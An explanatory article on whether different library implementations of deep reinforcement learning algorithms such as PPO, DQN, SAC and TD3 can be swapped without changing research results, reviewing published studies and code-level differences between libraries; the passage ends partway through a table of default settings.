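# Are deep reinforcement learning implementations interchangeable? The evidence and what it means for replication

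## Deep reinforcement learning algorithms and the code that runs them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights. Researchers have applied it to video games, board games, simulated and physical robots and, more recently, language models. They publish each new method as an algorithm, a learning rule written as equations or pseudocode. To run the algorithm, someone must write a program that carries it out, called an implementation. Popular algorithms have many implementations, most of them in libraries, which are maintained collections of ready-made code.

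Researchers often take a well-known algorithm for a comparison from whichever library is convenient and report the result as the algorithm's performance. This is valid only if the choice of library makes no difference. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* that it does, sometimes enough to reverse a finding. How this could happen depends on how much of the implementation an algorithm leaves to the programmer.

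### Agents, returns and learning targets

CartPole, a common beginner's task, has most of the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A simulated cart carries a hinged pole, and the learning program, or agent, has to keep the pole upright. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (the position and speed of the cart and pole), pushes the cart left or right, and collects a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips over. The agent's policy is its rule for turning an observation into an action, or into probabilities for each action. The return is the total reward of an episode, so a policy that drops the pole after 30 steps has a return of 30.

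During training most agents work with a discounted return, in which a reward *k* steps ahead counts only γ<sup>k</sup> times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a pole that never fell would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 100. (Papers usually report the undiscounted total, as Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out, so the published score is not quite the quantity the agent optimised.)

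The value function V(s) is the discounted return that the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. This function is unknown, so the agent trains a network to estimate it. The usual learning target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). If the estimate for the next state is 60, the target for the current state is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and training moves the current estimate towards it. Using the agent's own estimate in its target is called value bootstrapping. When the pole falls, there is no next state to value, so the target is just 1.

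CartPole also stops after 500 steps, even if the agent is doing well. This time limit is a truncation, because only the recording stops, whereas a fallen pole is a termination, because the task is over. Suppose a skilled agent's estimates are close to 100 when it reaches the limit. The last target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the program treats the stop as a truncation, but 1 if it treats it as a termination, even though the formula and the data are the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks confusing truncation with termination as the most consequential implementation detail.

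### Atari and MuJoCo

Most of the evidence on implementations comes from two families of test environments. The first, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. The agent sees the 210-by-160-pixel screen, chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, and receives the change in game score as its reward. The games range from Pong to mazes where rewards are rare. According to Castro, experiments traditionally last 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

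MuJoCo is a physics engine used for tasks in which an agent must move a simulated body. HalfCheetah runs, Hopper hops on one leg, and Walker2d walks on two. The agent typically reads joint angles and speeds and sets the force at each joint, so its actions are real numbers, whereas an Atari agent picks from a short list. Gym and its successor Gymnasium provide a common programming interface to both MuJoCo and Atari tasks.

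### The main algorithms

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) started the field's use of Atari games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The training target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the possible next actions, or r alone if the game has ended. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, which fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. Later versions compute the target with a separate copy of the network that is updated more slowly.

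PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, trains the policy directly. Its designers at OpenAI wanted to squeeze several rounds of training out of each batch of experience, which tends to push the policy too far in one go and wreck it. Their remedy, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is to maximise a clipped objective:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

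Here θ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over the time steps t in the batch. The ratio $r_t(\theta)$ (not the reward) is the probability of the action taken at step t under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This ε, typically set to 0.2, is different from the ε in DQN.

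Suppose the old policy pushed left with probability 0.5 and the new one does so with probability 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. With ε = 0.2, clipping limits the ratio to 1.2. If the advantage was 2, the unclipped product is 2.6 and the clipped one is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 if the probability rises further, so raising it doesn't improve the objective. If the advantage was −2, the products are −2.6 and −2.4. The minimum is −2.6, and training still lowers the probability. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three runs on each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty on large changes.

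The advantage is computed using a second network that estimates V. Each step has an error $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is now the reward. The advantage is the sum $\delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + \dots$ up to the end of the batch, where λ is a further discount, usually 0.95. The last exponent in the printed formula is T − t + 1, but it should be T − t − 1.

Three more algorithms recur in the evidence, all for continuous actions:

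- DDPG carries DQN's ideas over to real-valued actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used one network, the actor, to output an action and another, the critic, to estimate its value, and trained the actor towards actions that the critic rated higher.
- TD3 is DDPG with a correction for over-optimistic critics. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained two critics, used the lower of their estimates, and updated the actor less often.
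- SAC, or Soft Actor-Critic, rewards the agent for a high return and also for acting as randomly as possible, with a setting called the temperature to weigh one against the other. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic*. At the end of the same year a sequel from largely the same team, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, added automatic tuning of the temperature, so the name SAC covers two published algorithms.

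### One PPO training step, choice by choice

The PPO pseudocode takes up a few lines. Several copies of the environment each run for T steps, the program computes the advantages, and an optimiser then improves the objective over several passes (epochs) through the data in small random portions (minibatches). For MuJoCo, Schulman and colleagues list T = 2048, ten epochs and minibatches of 64, which makes 320 weight updates per batch of experience with a single copy of the environment. These numbers are hyperparameters, which the researcher sets before training. The paper gives them in tables but leaves out many other details. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) has the fullest list of these details and documents OpenAI's own PPO code line by line.

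The first choice is how to set the network's starting weights. The paper specifies two hidden layers of 64 units for MuJoCo but doesn't say how to initialise them. OpenAI's code uses orthogonal initialisation and scales the policy's output layer by 0.01, so that the untrained agent behaves nearly the same way in every state. A programmer who accepts a neural network toolkit's default initialisation starts from a different policy.

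The agent then collects experience, usually through wrappers, which are pieces of code that alter observations, rewards, actions or episode endings. For MuJoCo, OpenAI's wrapper rescales every observation by its running mean and variance, limits the result to between −10 and 10, and divides each reward by a running measure of how much the rewards vary. For Atari, the wrappers repeat each action for four frames, shrink the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels, stack the last four images, and reduce every reward to +1, 0 or −1. Most of this Atari processing comes from the DQN work, and none of it from the PPO paper. One Atari wrapper presses the fire button at the start of games that need it, and according to the ICLR Blog Track post, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from. Another determines whether losing a life ends the episode, and Castro found that the default differs between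 libraries.

Some episodes will end partway through the 2048 steps, and the published advantage formula has no term for this. Every working implementation has to add one that sets the value of the next state to zero after a real ending, and has to decide how to handle a time limit. OpenAI's code treats a time limit as a real ending, which is the mistake from the CartPole example. The ICLR Blog Track team thought this was wrong in principle but copied it to match the original.

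OpenAI's code normalises advantages within each minibatch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Another implementation might normalise over the whole batch, or not at all. This choice can change an advantage's sign. An action with an advantage of +1 in a minibatch with a mean of +2 gets a negative normalised advantage, so the update makes that action less likely. If the shuffle had put it in a minibatch with a mean below +1, the update would have made it more likely.

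Finally, implementations can differ in how they update the weights. OpenAI's code joins the gradients of the policy and value networks into one vector and clips it, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds 0.5. The programmer decides whether to clip gradients, at what length, and whether to measure the two networks' gradients together. The programmer also chooses a small constant in the Adam optimiser, which OpenAI's code sets to 10⁻⁵. The defaults in the two main toolkits are 10⁻⁸ for PyTorch and 10⁻⁷ for TensorFlow.

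Following the paper exactly does not reproduce OpenAI's program either. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues list three epochs and a clipping range that shrinks to zero during training, while the defaults that the ICLR Blog Track team copied from the code are four epochs and a fixed range of 0.1. For MuJoCo, the paper lists a constant step size, but the code lowers it steadily to zero.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues call such additions code-level optimizations, meaning changes that appear only in the code or that a paper mentions as minor details. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the stronger claim that the implementation is part of the algorithm. On that view, "PPO" names a family of related programs, and what matters is how closely they resemble one another. The distinction between algorithm and implementation is still useful,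 though, because papers report results under the family name.

### Libraries, and why researchers leave the original code

Hundal and colleagues listed 18 libraries and found DQN in 16 and PPO in 16. The table introduces the seven that come up often. Its last column gives the year of each library's latest code change at the time of their count.

| Library | Purpose | DQN | PPO | Last change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
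| Baselines | OpenAI's research code, for replicating and refining algorithms quickly; home of the official PPO | yes | yes | 2020 |
| Stable Baselines3 | Tested reference versions to compare new work against | yes | yes | 2024 |
| CleanRL | Each algorithm in one readable script | yes | yes | 2024 |
| RLlib | Training spread over many machines | yes | yes | 2024 |
| Tianshou | Modular parts for building agents | yes | yes | 2024 |
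| Dopamine | Google's research code, for replicating and refining algorithms quickly | yes | no | 2024 |
| Spinning Up | Teaching | no | yes | 2020 |

The original Stable Baselines began as a copy of OpenAI's Baselines with more documentation and other features (*Learning to Play*, 2026), and Stable Baselines3 is its successor. According to *Stable-Baselines3*, the paper that introduced the newer library, its developers checked its algorithms against published learning curves and covered most functions with automatic tests. Most libraries spread an algorithm over many files and classes so that users can swap parts, whereas CleanRL keeps it in a single script (*CleanQRL*, 2025). Modular libraries can be hard for students to follow, and Altahhan (2026) complains in *rl_rob* that production libraries hide the update rule behind layers of engineering.

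Researchers have practical reasons for not using the original code. It may no longer install. Hundal and colleagues wanted to use the original DQN as a reference for comparison, but they had trouble installing it and used Dopamine's version because DQN's own authors had vouched for it. The code may also be unmaintained. OpenAI's Baselines was last changed in January 2020 and relies on an outdated version of TensorFlow that many newcomers cannot read. Or the implementation may not fit the environment. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* table lists DDPG, TD3 and SAC as accepting only continuous actions and DQN only discrete ones, so anyone who wants to use SAC on an Atari game, which has discrete actions, needs another implementation.

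It is also not always clear which program is the original. OpenAI released its PPO code in July 2017, released a rewritten version that November, and kept revising it until 2020. Official versions of PPO have different scores on the Atari game Breakout: the paper gives 274.8, the documentation for a 2018 revision gives 114.3, and the ICLR Blog Track team got about 409 from the final version.

### Three strengths of the assumption

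The interchangeability assumption is the belief that one implementation can replace another. It is natural to believe this about libraries, which *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025) describes as a consistent and reliable base for using and developing algorithms. The assumption can mean at least three things.

Implementations can be interchangeable in three senses. In the strongest sense, PPO from one library earns the same return as PPO from another, apart from the variation that any single program shows from run to run. In a weaker sense, the scores may differ, but the algorithms keep the same ranking. The sense that matters most to a reader is that a paper's conclusions would still hold with other code.

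In an invented example, library A's PPO, TD3 and SAC score 3,000, 4,800 and 5,000 on a task, and library B's score 2,000, 4,100 and 3,900. All three scores differ between the libraries, but the rankings differ only in the order of TD3 and SAC. The conclusion that both of them beat PPO would hold with either library, but a recommendation of SAC over TD3 would hold only with library A.

If two libraries give every algorithm in a comparison the same score, they also rank the algorithms the same way, but they can produce the same ranking from different scores. A conclusion can be less or more specific than a ranking. For example, "SAC scores two-thirds higher than PPO" can be true in library A and false in library B even if SAC beats PPO in both.

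A paper's design determines which version of interchangeability it depends on. If all its algorithms come from one library, a reader who uses another needs only the rankings to carry over. If the researchers build their new method on one library's PPO and compare it with another library's PPO, they need the two implementations to score equally, because any gap between them will look like an effect of the new method. Later sections test each version separately, since a study can refute one without refuting another. For example, running PPO alone in five libraries can show that scores differ, but testing rankings requires running several algorithms in each library.

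Researchers can check a conclusion by reproducing or replicating the study. Reproduction means rerunning a study with its own code, and replication means repeating it with independently written code or a new setup. A successful reproduction is not evidence that implementations are interchangeable, because it uses the same one. A replication with a different implementation does test this, but a failure is hard to interpret because the original result may have been due to chance, or the new program may differ from the old one in some detail that matters. Researchers use both words loosely. The ICLR Blog Track team call their PPO a reproduction, although they wrote it from scratch to match OpenAI's, and Hundal and colleagues ask for replicability studies to test whether claims can be reproduced.

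## How often published studies treat implementations as interchangeable

Before they began their study, Hundal and colleagues knew of four papers that treated implementations as interchangeable. To find out whether the practice was more widespread, they searched the papers accepted in 2023 by two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS (3,584 papers) and ICML (1,865 papers). Their script selected papers with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries, using the search terms RLlib, Baselines3, Tianshou, CleanRL and Baselines. Among these, they found ten NeurIPS papers and six ICML papers that treated implementations as interchangeable. Seven more from other venues brought the total to 23, published from 2017 to 2024.

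The count of 23 studies covers two practices. Substitution means using an implementation other than the original, such as a library's SAC instead of the code from SAC's inventors. Mixing means using two implementations of the same algorithm in different experiments within one study. Mixing always involves substitution, because at most one of the two programs can be the original. The paper gives examples of both but doesn't say how many of the 23 did each, even though mixing is much riskier.

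### Substituting one implementation for another

*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) studied agents whose environment changes, for example when the pole in CartPole gets longer or a simulated four-legged robot gets heavier. It proposed a new way of feeding information about these changes into the policy network and compared it with four other designs. All five used SAC and had roughly the same number of network weights, so that only the network design would differ. A weakness in the SAC code would affect all five. It could still change their order if it hurt one design more than another, but the reported gap is wide. The standard design appends the information to the observation, and on CartPole it performed clearly worse with 20 irrelevant inputs than the new design did with 100.

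Chiappa, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new kind of random exploration for bodies with many joints or muscles. They added it to SAC for simulated walking and to PPO for simulated arms and hands. On the walking tasks, their baselines scored higher than the pre-trained agents in RL Zoo, a public collection, possibly because the baselines trained on more steps. This is evidence that the new method didn't just beat an unusually weak baseline. But the comparison doesn't check their SAC against the original SAC code, and it doesn't cover the paper's PPO, which is what Hundal and colleagues object to.

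Their remaining example of substitution is a study by Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, in which agents share selected experiences with one another. The study used a replacement for the original DQN.

### Mixing implementations within a study

When a study compares methods using different implementations, a difference between the programs can be mistaken for a difference between the methods. If the measured gap is small, even a small difference between the programs is enough to create, hide or reverse it.

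Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, entered six PPO-based agents in a public competition to defend a simulated computer network. They built five with RLlib and one with Stable Baselines3.

| Agent | Library | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Ensemble | RLlib | −57.14 |
| Ensemble | RLlib | −58.62 |
| Transfer Learning | RLlib | −69.91 |
| Transfer Learning + Embedding | RLlib | −72.26 |
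| Tuned PPO | Stable Baselines3 | −73.44 |
| Hierarchical PPO | RLlib | −120.15 |

Tuned PPO finished 3.53 points behind Transfer Learning and 1.18 behind the version with an embedding. If it had scored four points higher in RLlib, a gain of about 5%, it would have beaten both. Wolk and colleagues did not run the same agent in both libraries, so the size of the library's effect is unknown. The RLlib agents also explored using a curiosity method, while Tuned PPO used Gaussian noise, and the training schedules differed.

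The paper puts little weight on these close scores and reports that the agents' results overlapped heavily from game to game. It mainly concludes that the ensembles, groups of PPO agents that vote on each action, did best. Mixing libraries probably doesn't threaten this conclusion, because the ensembles beat Tuned PPO by about 15 points and their closest rivals also came from RLlib.

The study's claim about robustness is more open to doubt. When Wolk and colleagues altered four of the simulated machines and the attacker's route between them, Tuned PPO's score worsened by 29.6%, while the other five agents' scores worsened by between 47.3% and 190.8%. The team attributes this difference to the Gaussian noise. But Tuned PPO was also the only agent from Stable Baselines3, so something else in that library's PPO could be responsible.

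The other example of mixing is *Reinforcement Learning-Based Global Programming for Energy Efficiency in Multi-Cell Interference Networks* (Raghunath, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which used SAC to set the transmission power of wireless devices. According to Hundal and colleagues, the study used one SAC implementation for a single agent and another for several agents, and the results differed only marginally. A change of implementation could easily reverse such a small difference, or it could have masked a larger one. The abstract's claim that the solutions come close to the global optimum is safer because it compares the results with a fixed standard.

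### What the count leaves open

Most of the 5,449 papers that NeurIPS and ICML accepted have nothing to do with reinforcement learning, so it means little that the 16 conference papers make up 0.3% of them. A useful denominator would be the number of papers that used an existing deep reinforcement learning algorithm as a baseline or building block. Hundal and colleagues report neither this number nor how many papers passed their filter, so the 16 could be most of the relevant papers or a small minority.

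The filter probably missed many cases. It skipped any paper without "Reinforcement Learning" in the title. As described, it also skipped papers that cite only one library, although such papers can still substitute one implementation for another. The filter may have been looser in practice, because a case-insensitive search for "Baselines" also matches the common word "baselines" and part of "Baselines3". Unless the team excluded such matches, a paper that cited only Stable Baselines3 would have counted as citing two libraries. The 16 are best read as a minimum. The seven papers from other venues cannot be used to estimate a rate, because the paper describes no systematic search for them.

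Researchers can use a substitute without believing that all implementations are alike. Beukman and colleagues needed only the ranking of their five designs to stay the same in other code. A researcher can make a substitute much safer by first showing that it matches the original's scores on the same tasks. The review doesn't separate papers that did this from papers that didn't.

It also doesn't show that any of the 23 papers reached a wrong conclusion. Hundal and colleagues repeated one of the studies, Islam and colleagues (2017), with a different implementation, and two of its three outcomes changed. Even so, they describe the original outcomes as "not incorrect". The argument for re-examining the other papers is that something could have gone wrong in them.

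### What papers disclose about their code

Readers can judge the risk only if a paper identifies its implementation and settings, and many papers leave these out. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Each paper came from a highly ranked venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Twenty-one reported their hyperparameters completely, 24 reported some, and 21 reported none. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for incomplete reporting and ten other problems. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings and gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

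Knowing which library a study used matters more when the paper omits its hyperparameters. If a paper says only that it used PPO, a reader has to guess that the researchers kept the default settings, and then needs to know which library's defaults those were. A wrong guess can change the results considerably. McFadden and colleagues trained Stable Baselines3's PPO on a remake of the network-defence task that Wolk and colleagues used, with 20 runs for each setting. Changing just the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping range led to very different scores.

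Surveys of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act as a team, have also compared the scores that different papers publish for the same algorithm. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, annotated 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. Reported scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, varied widely on battles from the video game StarCraft. On one battle map, differences in game version and training length explained part of the spread. But papers that matched on both, and on every implementation and evaluation detail they mentioned, still reported different scores.

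Gorsane and colleagues attribute the remaining spread to unreported details of the implementation or the evaluation. Chance could also explain some of it, since most of the papers used few training runs and a third gave no measure of uncertainty. The survey therefore shows that a published QMIX score poorly predicts what another team's QMIX will achieve, but it does not show how much of the disagreement comes from code.

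Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that QMIX scores still varied widely, except on easy maps that are trivial for newer algorithms. The variation remained even though the field had a common benchmark and a shared code framework by then. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022.

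Papers sometimes use one name for different algorithms. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, examined five papers on offline multi-agent learning, where agents learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. All five compared their new method with a baseline called multi-agent CQL, or a variant of that name. CQL is a single-agent algorithm, and there are several ways to extend it to a team. The five papers used different ones, and only one released the full code for its version. When Formanek and colleagues tested two plausible versions on three StarCraft maps, one version did better on one map and the other did better on another. The two versions have different learning rules, so this isn't strictly a case of implementations failing to be interchangeable. But a reader who sees only the name cannot tell whether two papers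 differ in their code or in their algorithm.

Formanek and colleagues also wrote simple baselines and trained them on datasets from the earlier papers. On 35 of 47 datasets, these matched or beat the best published result, which suggests that some of the new methods had only beaten weak baselines. The count somewhat favors the simple baselines because it uses the best one for each dataset. The three multi-agent surveys are also not fully independent, because they share an author and all come from the company InstaDeep.

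The training described in recent reports on language models is often no easier to repeat. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, read the technical reports of 13 large models with publicly released weights, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. Five reports name a public training framework. Seven of the models were trained with in-house systems, and one report doesn't state what software its developers used. Anyone repeating the training of those eight models would probably have to use different software.

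Naming a library may not be enough to identify the code a study ran, because developers revise their libraries, as OpenAI did with its PPO. In the two most recent of these surveys, McFadden and colleagues counted hyperparameters and Pan listed frameworks by name. Neither reports how many papers state which version of a library they used.

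## What differs between libraries when the code is read side by side

If a paper names its library and version, a reader can look up in the code whatever the paper left out. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Janssens compared the code for PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. TorchRL is a collection of building blocks for the PyTorch toolkit, with complete example programs for popular algorithms. Janssens found differences in all three algorithms, including the starting weights and what counts as a timestep. Some claims in the thesis are wrong, however, because they contradict the libraries' source code or the thesis's own tables.

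The table gives the default behaviour of the three PPO programs for continuous actions, mostly as Janssens describes it. *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* confirms the last four entries in the Stable-Baselines3 column.

| Detail | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions outside the limits | clip | clip | squash |
| Time limit | adds the next state's value | treats it as a real ending | adds the next state's value |
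| Observation and reward normalisation | left to the user | built in | left to the user |
| Learning rate | constant | falls to zero | falls to zero |
| Value-loss clipping | off | on | off |
| Gradient clipping | at 0.5 | at 0.5 | none |
| Minibatch setting | size | number | size |

Most of these details come from the list of 37 that the ICLR Blog Track team compiled from OpenAI's code. Thirteen apply to any task, nine to Atari, nine to continuous control, five to networks with memory, and one to games in which each action has several parts. They vary in importance. For example, one of the 13 general details is a set of debug variables used only to monitor training.

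The team also collected the scores that libraries had published. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL follow OpenAI's final code closely. On the Atari game Breakout, they scored 398 and about 402, compared with 409 for OpenAI's code and 201 for RLlib. But on HalfCheetah, Stable Baselines3 scored 5,819 and CleanRL about 1,683, even though CleanRL trained for twice as many steps. The two used different versions of the environment, so the gap could come from the code or the set-up.

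### Starting weights and action limits

OpenAI's code initializes the value network's output layer with a scale of 1 and the policy network's with 0.01. Janssens reports the reverse for Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the developers of both libraries wrote their PPO to match OpenAI's, and the ICLR Blog Track team's program uses the same values as OpenAI's code.

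According to the thesis, TorchRL differs by scaling every layer of the policy network by 1 and every layer of the value network by 0.01. The value network's three layers together shrink a signal to about a millionth of its size, so the untrained network estimates nearly zero for every state. Unlike OpenAI's untrained policy, TorchRL's already produces outputs that vary with the observation.

The programs also handle action limits differently. A simulated joint might accept forces between −1 and 1, but PPO draws its actions from a normal distribution, which has no limits. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL clip the draw, so 1.7 becomes 1. TorchRL passes it through tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1.

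OpenAI's policy starts with a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 32% of an untrained agent's sampled actions fall outside −1 to 1. Clipping moves these actions exactly to the limits, while tanh puts none there. Later in training, the same network output still leads to different actions. An output of −0.6 remains −0.6 under clipping and becomes −0.54 under tanh. An action of 0.95 requires an output of 0.95 under clipping and 1.83 under tanh. Janssens points out that weights trained with one design therefore cannot be used with the other.

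All three libraries squash SAC's actions with tanh and correct each action's probability for the squashing. CleanRL and TorchRL also correct for stretching the action from the range −1 to 1 to the joint's real limits. Stable Baselines3 trains on actions in the −1 to 1 range, so it doesn't need this second correction. If the real limits are ±1, the extra term is zero. If they are ±0.4, the logarithm of the probability differs by 0.92 for each joint. Automatic temperature tuning steers the policy towards a target entropy, a measure of randomness, so with the same target CleanRL's agent would act more randomly than Stable Baselines3's on a task with ±0.4 limits.

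### Episodes that end at a time limit

According to Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, the Gym interface before version 0.26 made it easy to mistake truncation for termination because the environment returned a single signal, *done*, for any end of an episode. Programs commonly computed the learning target as r + γ(1 − done)V(s′), which drops the next state's value at a time limit as well as at a real ending. Newer versions return separate signals for truncation and termination, and the correct target is r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′).

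In the CartPole example, the correct target at the limit was 100 and the incorrect one was 1. One wrong target in 500 steps may seem harmless, but the error spreads to the other estimates. A balanced pole looks much the same at step 20 as at step 500, and the agent cannot see the clock. As a simplification, suppose that every state looks the same to the value network. Its estimate then settles where

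$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{499}{500} \times V$$

because one step in 500 has no next value. The solution is about 83, when the correct value is 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, as in most MuJoCo tasks, the estimate would be 91. With the 50-step limit of Reacher, a robot-arm task, it would be 34. The same mistake can therefore matter a great deal on one task and little on another.

Whether it is a mistake to drop the value of the last state at a time limit depends on the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent should do as well as possible within a fixed period, the limit is a real ending, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. In a small grid world with two goals, the standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that was also given the remaining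 time learned to stay where it was when it could not reach a goal. If the task has no natural end and the limit only serves to vary the training data, the program should bootstrap from the last state. MuJoCo's running tasks are usually of this kind.

CleanRL's PPO treats a time limit as the true end of an episode, as OpenAI's does. In an open issue that Janssens quotes, CleanRL's developers write that this "does not seem to result in significant performance differences". Stable Baselines3 adds the discounted value of the final state to the last reward, which gives the correct target. Its changelog lists proper handling of time limits for PPO and similar algorithms as a new feature of a later release, so earlier versions did not do this. Two papers that used "PPO from Stable Baselines3" may therefore have used different training targets.

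Stable Baselines3's TD3 does separate time limits from real endings, although Janssens also reports that it does not. The code that collects experience stores the same signal for both, but it also records which endings were time limits. The replay buffer uses this record to cancel the signal for time limits when it supplies training data. Janssens examined the lines that fill the buffer and overlooked the buffer itself. According to a comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm*, only buffers saved before version 2.1.0 keep the older behaviour. The supposed flaw therefore does not explain the library's unusual TD3 scores, though the thesis offers it as one reason for them.

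Handling time limits correctly does not always raise the score. CleanRL's DQN used the same replay buffer, and its score had dropped on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock itself up a hill. Weights & Biases' *MountainCar v0 Regression Investigation* tentatively attributes the drop to the buffer, and switching off the buffer's handling of time limits restored the earlier performance.

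### Value-loss clipping

OpenAI's code also limits how far the value estimate can move in one round of training, much as PPO's clipped objective limits the policy. Let R be the return that the value network should predict, V<sub>old</sub> its estimate before the round, V<sub>new</sub> its current estimate and V<sub>clip</sub> the current estimate after limiting its distance from V<sub>old</sub> to ε. The loss for one state is

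$$\max\left[(V_{new}-R)^2,\ (V_{clip}-R)^2\right]$$

*Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2* shows that Stable Baselines, the predecessor of Stable Baselines3, also took the larger of the two errors, whereas Stable Baselines3 uses only the second.

Suppose the old value estimate is 0, the new estimate is 1, the clip range is 0.2 and the return is 0. The new estimate is further from the return than the old one, which can happen because training on other states changes the same weights. Its squared error is 1. Clipping changes the estimate to 0.2, which has a squared error of 0.04. OpenAI's formula uses the larger error, 1, and its gradient pulls the estimate back towards 0. Stable Baselines3's formula uses 0.04 and gives no gradient to correct the estimate, because a small change in the new estimate leaves the clipped one at 0.2.

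If the return is 1, the unclipped error is 0 and the clipped error is 0.64, so both formulas give 0.64 and no gradient. They differ only when an estimate has moved beyond the clip range and has either passed the return or moved away from it.

The thesis's formula for Stable Baselines3 squares the difference between the clipped and unclipped estimates and omits the return, so a value network trained on that loss would learn nothing about rewards. The clipped half of the formula for the other two libraries has the same misprint. The thesis is right, though, that Stable Baselines3 does not take a maximum.

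Most users of Stable Baselines3 aren't affected by this difference, because value-function clipping is off by default. Those who turn it on also have to consider the scale of the rewards, as the library's documentation warns. A clipping range of 0.2 is wide for values near 1 but allows almost no movement for values in the hundreds. CleanRL normalises rewards before clipping, while Stable Baselines3 does so only if the user adds a wrapper.

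The older Stable Baselines halves the squared error in the value loss before multiplying it by the value coefficient, but Stable Baselines3 does not. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore gives the value loss twice as much weight in Stable Baselines3.

### Loss formulas in SAC

Janssens found that Stable Baselines3 halves the squared error of SAC's critics, as the published formula does, and that CleanRL and TorchRL don't. This difference should hardly matter because all three train the critics with Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so doubling the loss leaves the weight updates almost unchanged.

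The libraries also use different formulas to tune the temperature α. CleanRL minimises −αg, while Stable Baselines3 and TorchRL minimise −(log α)g, where g is the average of log π + H, log π is the log-probability of the agent's actions and H is the target entropy. Janssens describes the second version as the published one, but the thesis's summary of the algorithm uses α, not log α, so CleanRL is closer to the paper.

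All three programs adjust log α, and the gradient with respect to it is −αg in CleanRL and −g in the other two. Both gradients move the temperature in the same direction and are zero when g is zero. When α is 0.01, CleanRL's gradient is a hundred times smaller. Adam removes much of this difference in scale, but not all of it while α is changing.

One of the thesis's other SAC claims is doubtful. It says Stable Baselines3's learning rate for the temperature starts at 1 and falls steadily. The setting it cites, `ent_coef`, is the library's name for the temperature itself, so the 1 is probably the starting temperature.

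### Update ratios, warm-up and counting steps

TD3 and SAC begin with a warm-up, during which the agent collects experience without training. Janssens reports that the length of this warm-up and several other defaults differ widely between libraries.

| Default | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 warm-up, in steps | 100 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| SAC warm-up, in steps | 100 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
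| TD3 hidden layers | 400 and 300 units | 256 and 256 | 256 and 256 |
| TD3 exploration noise | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
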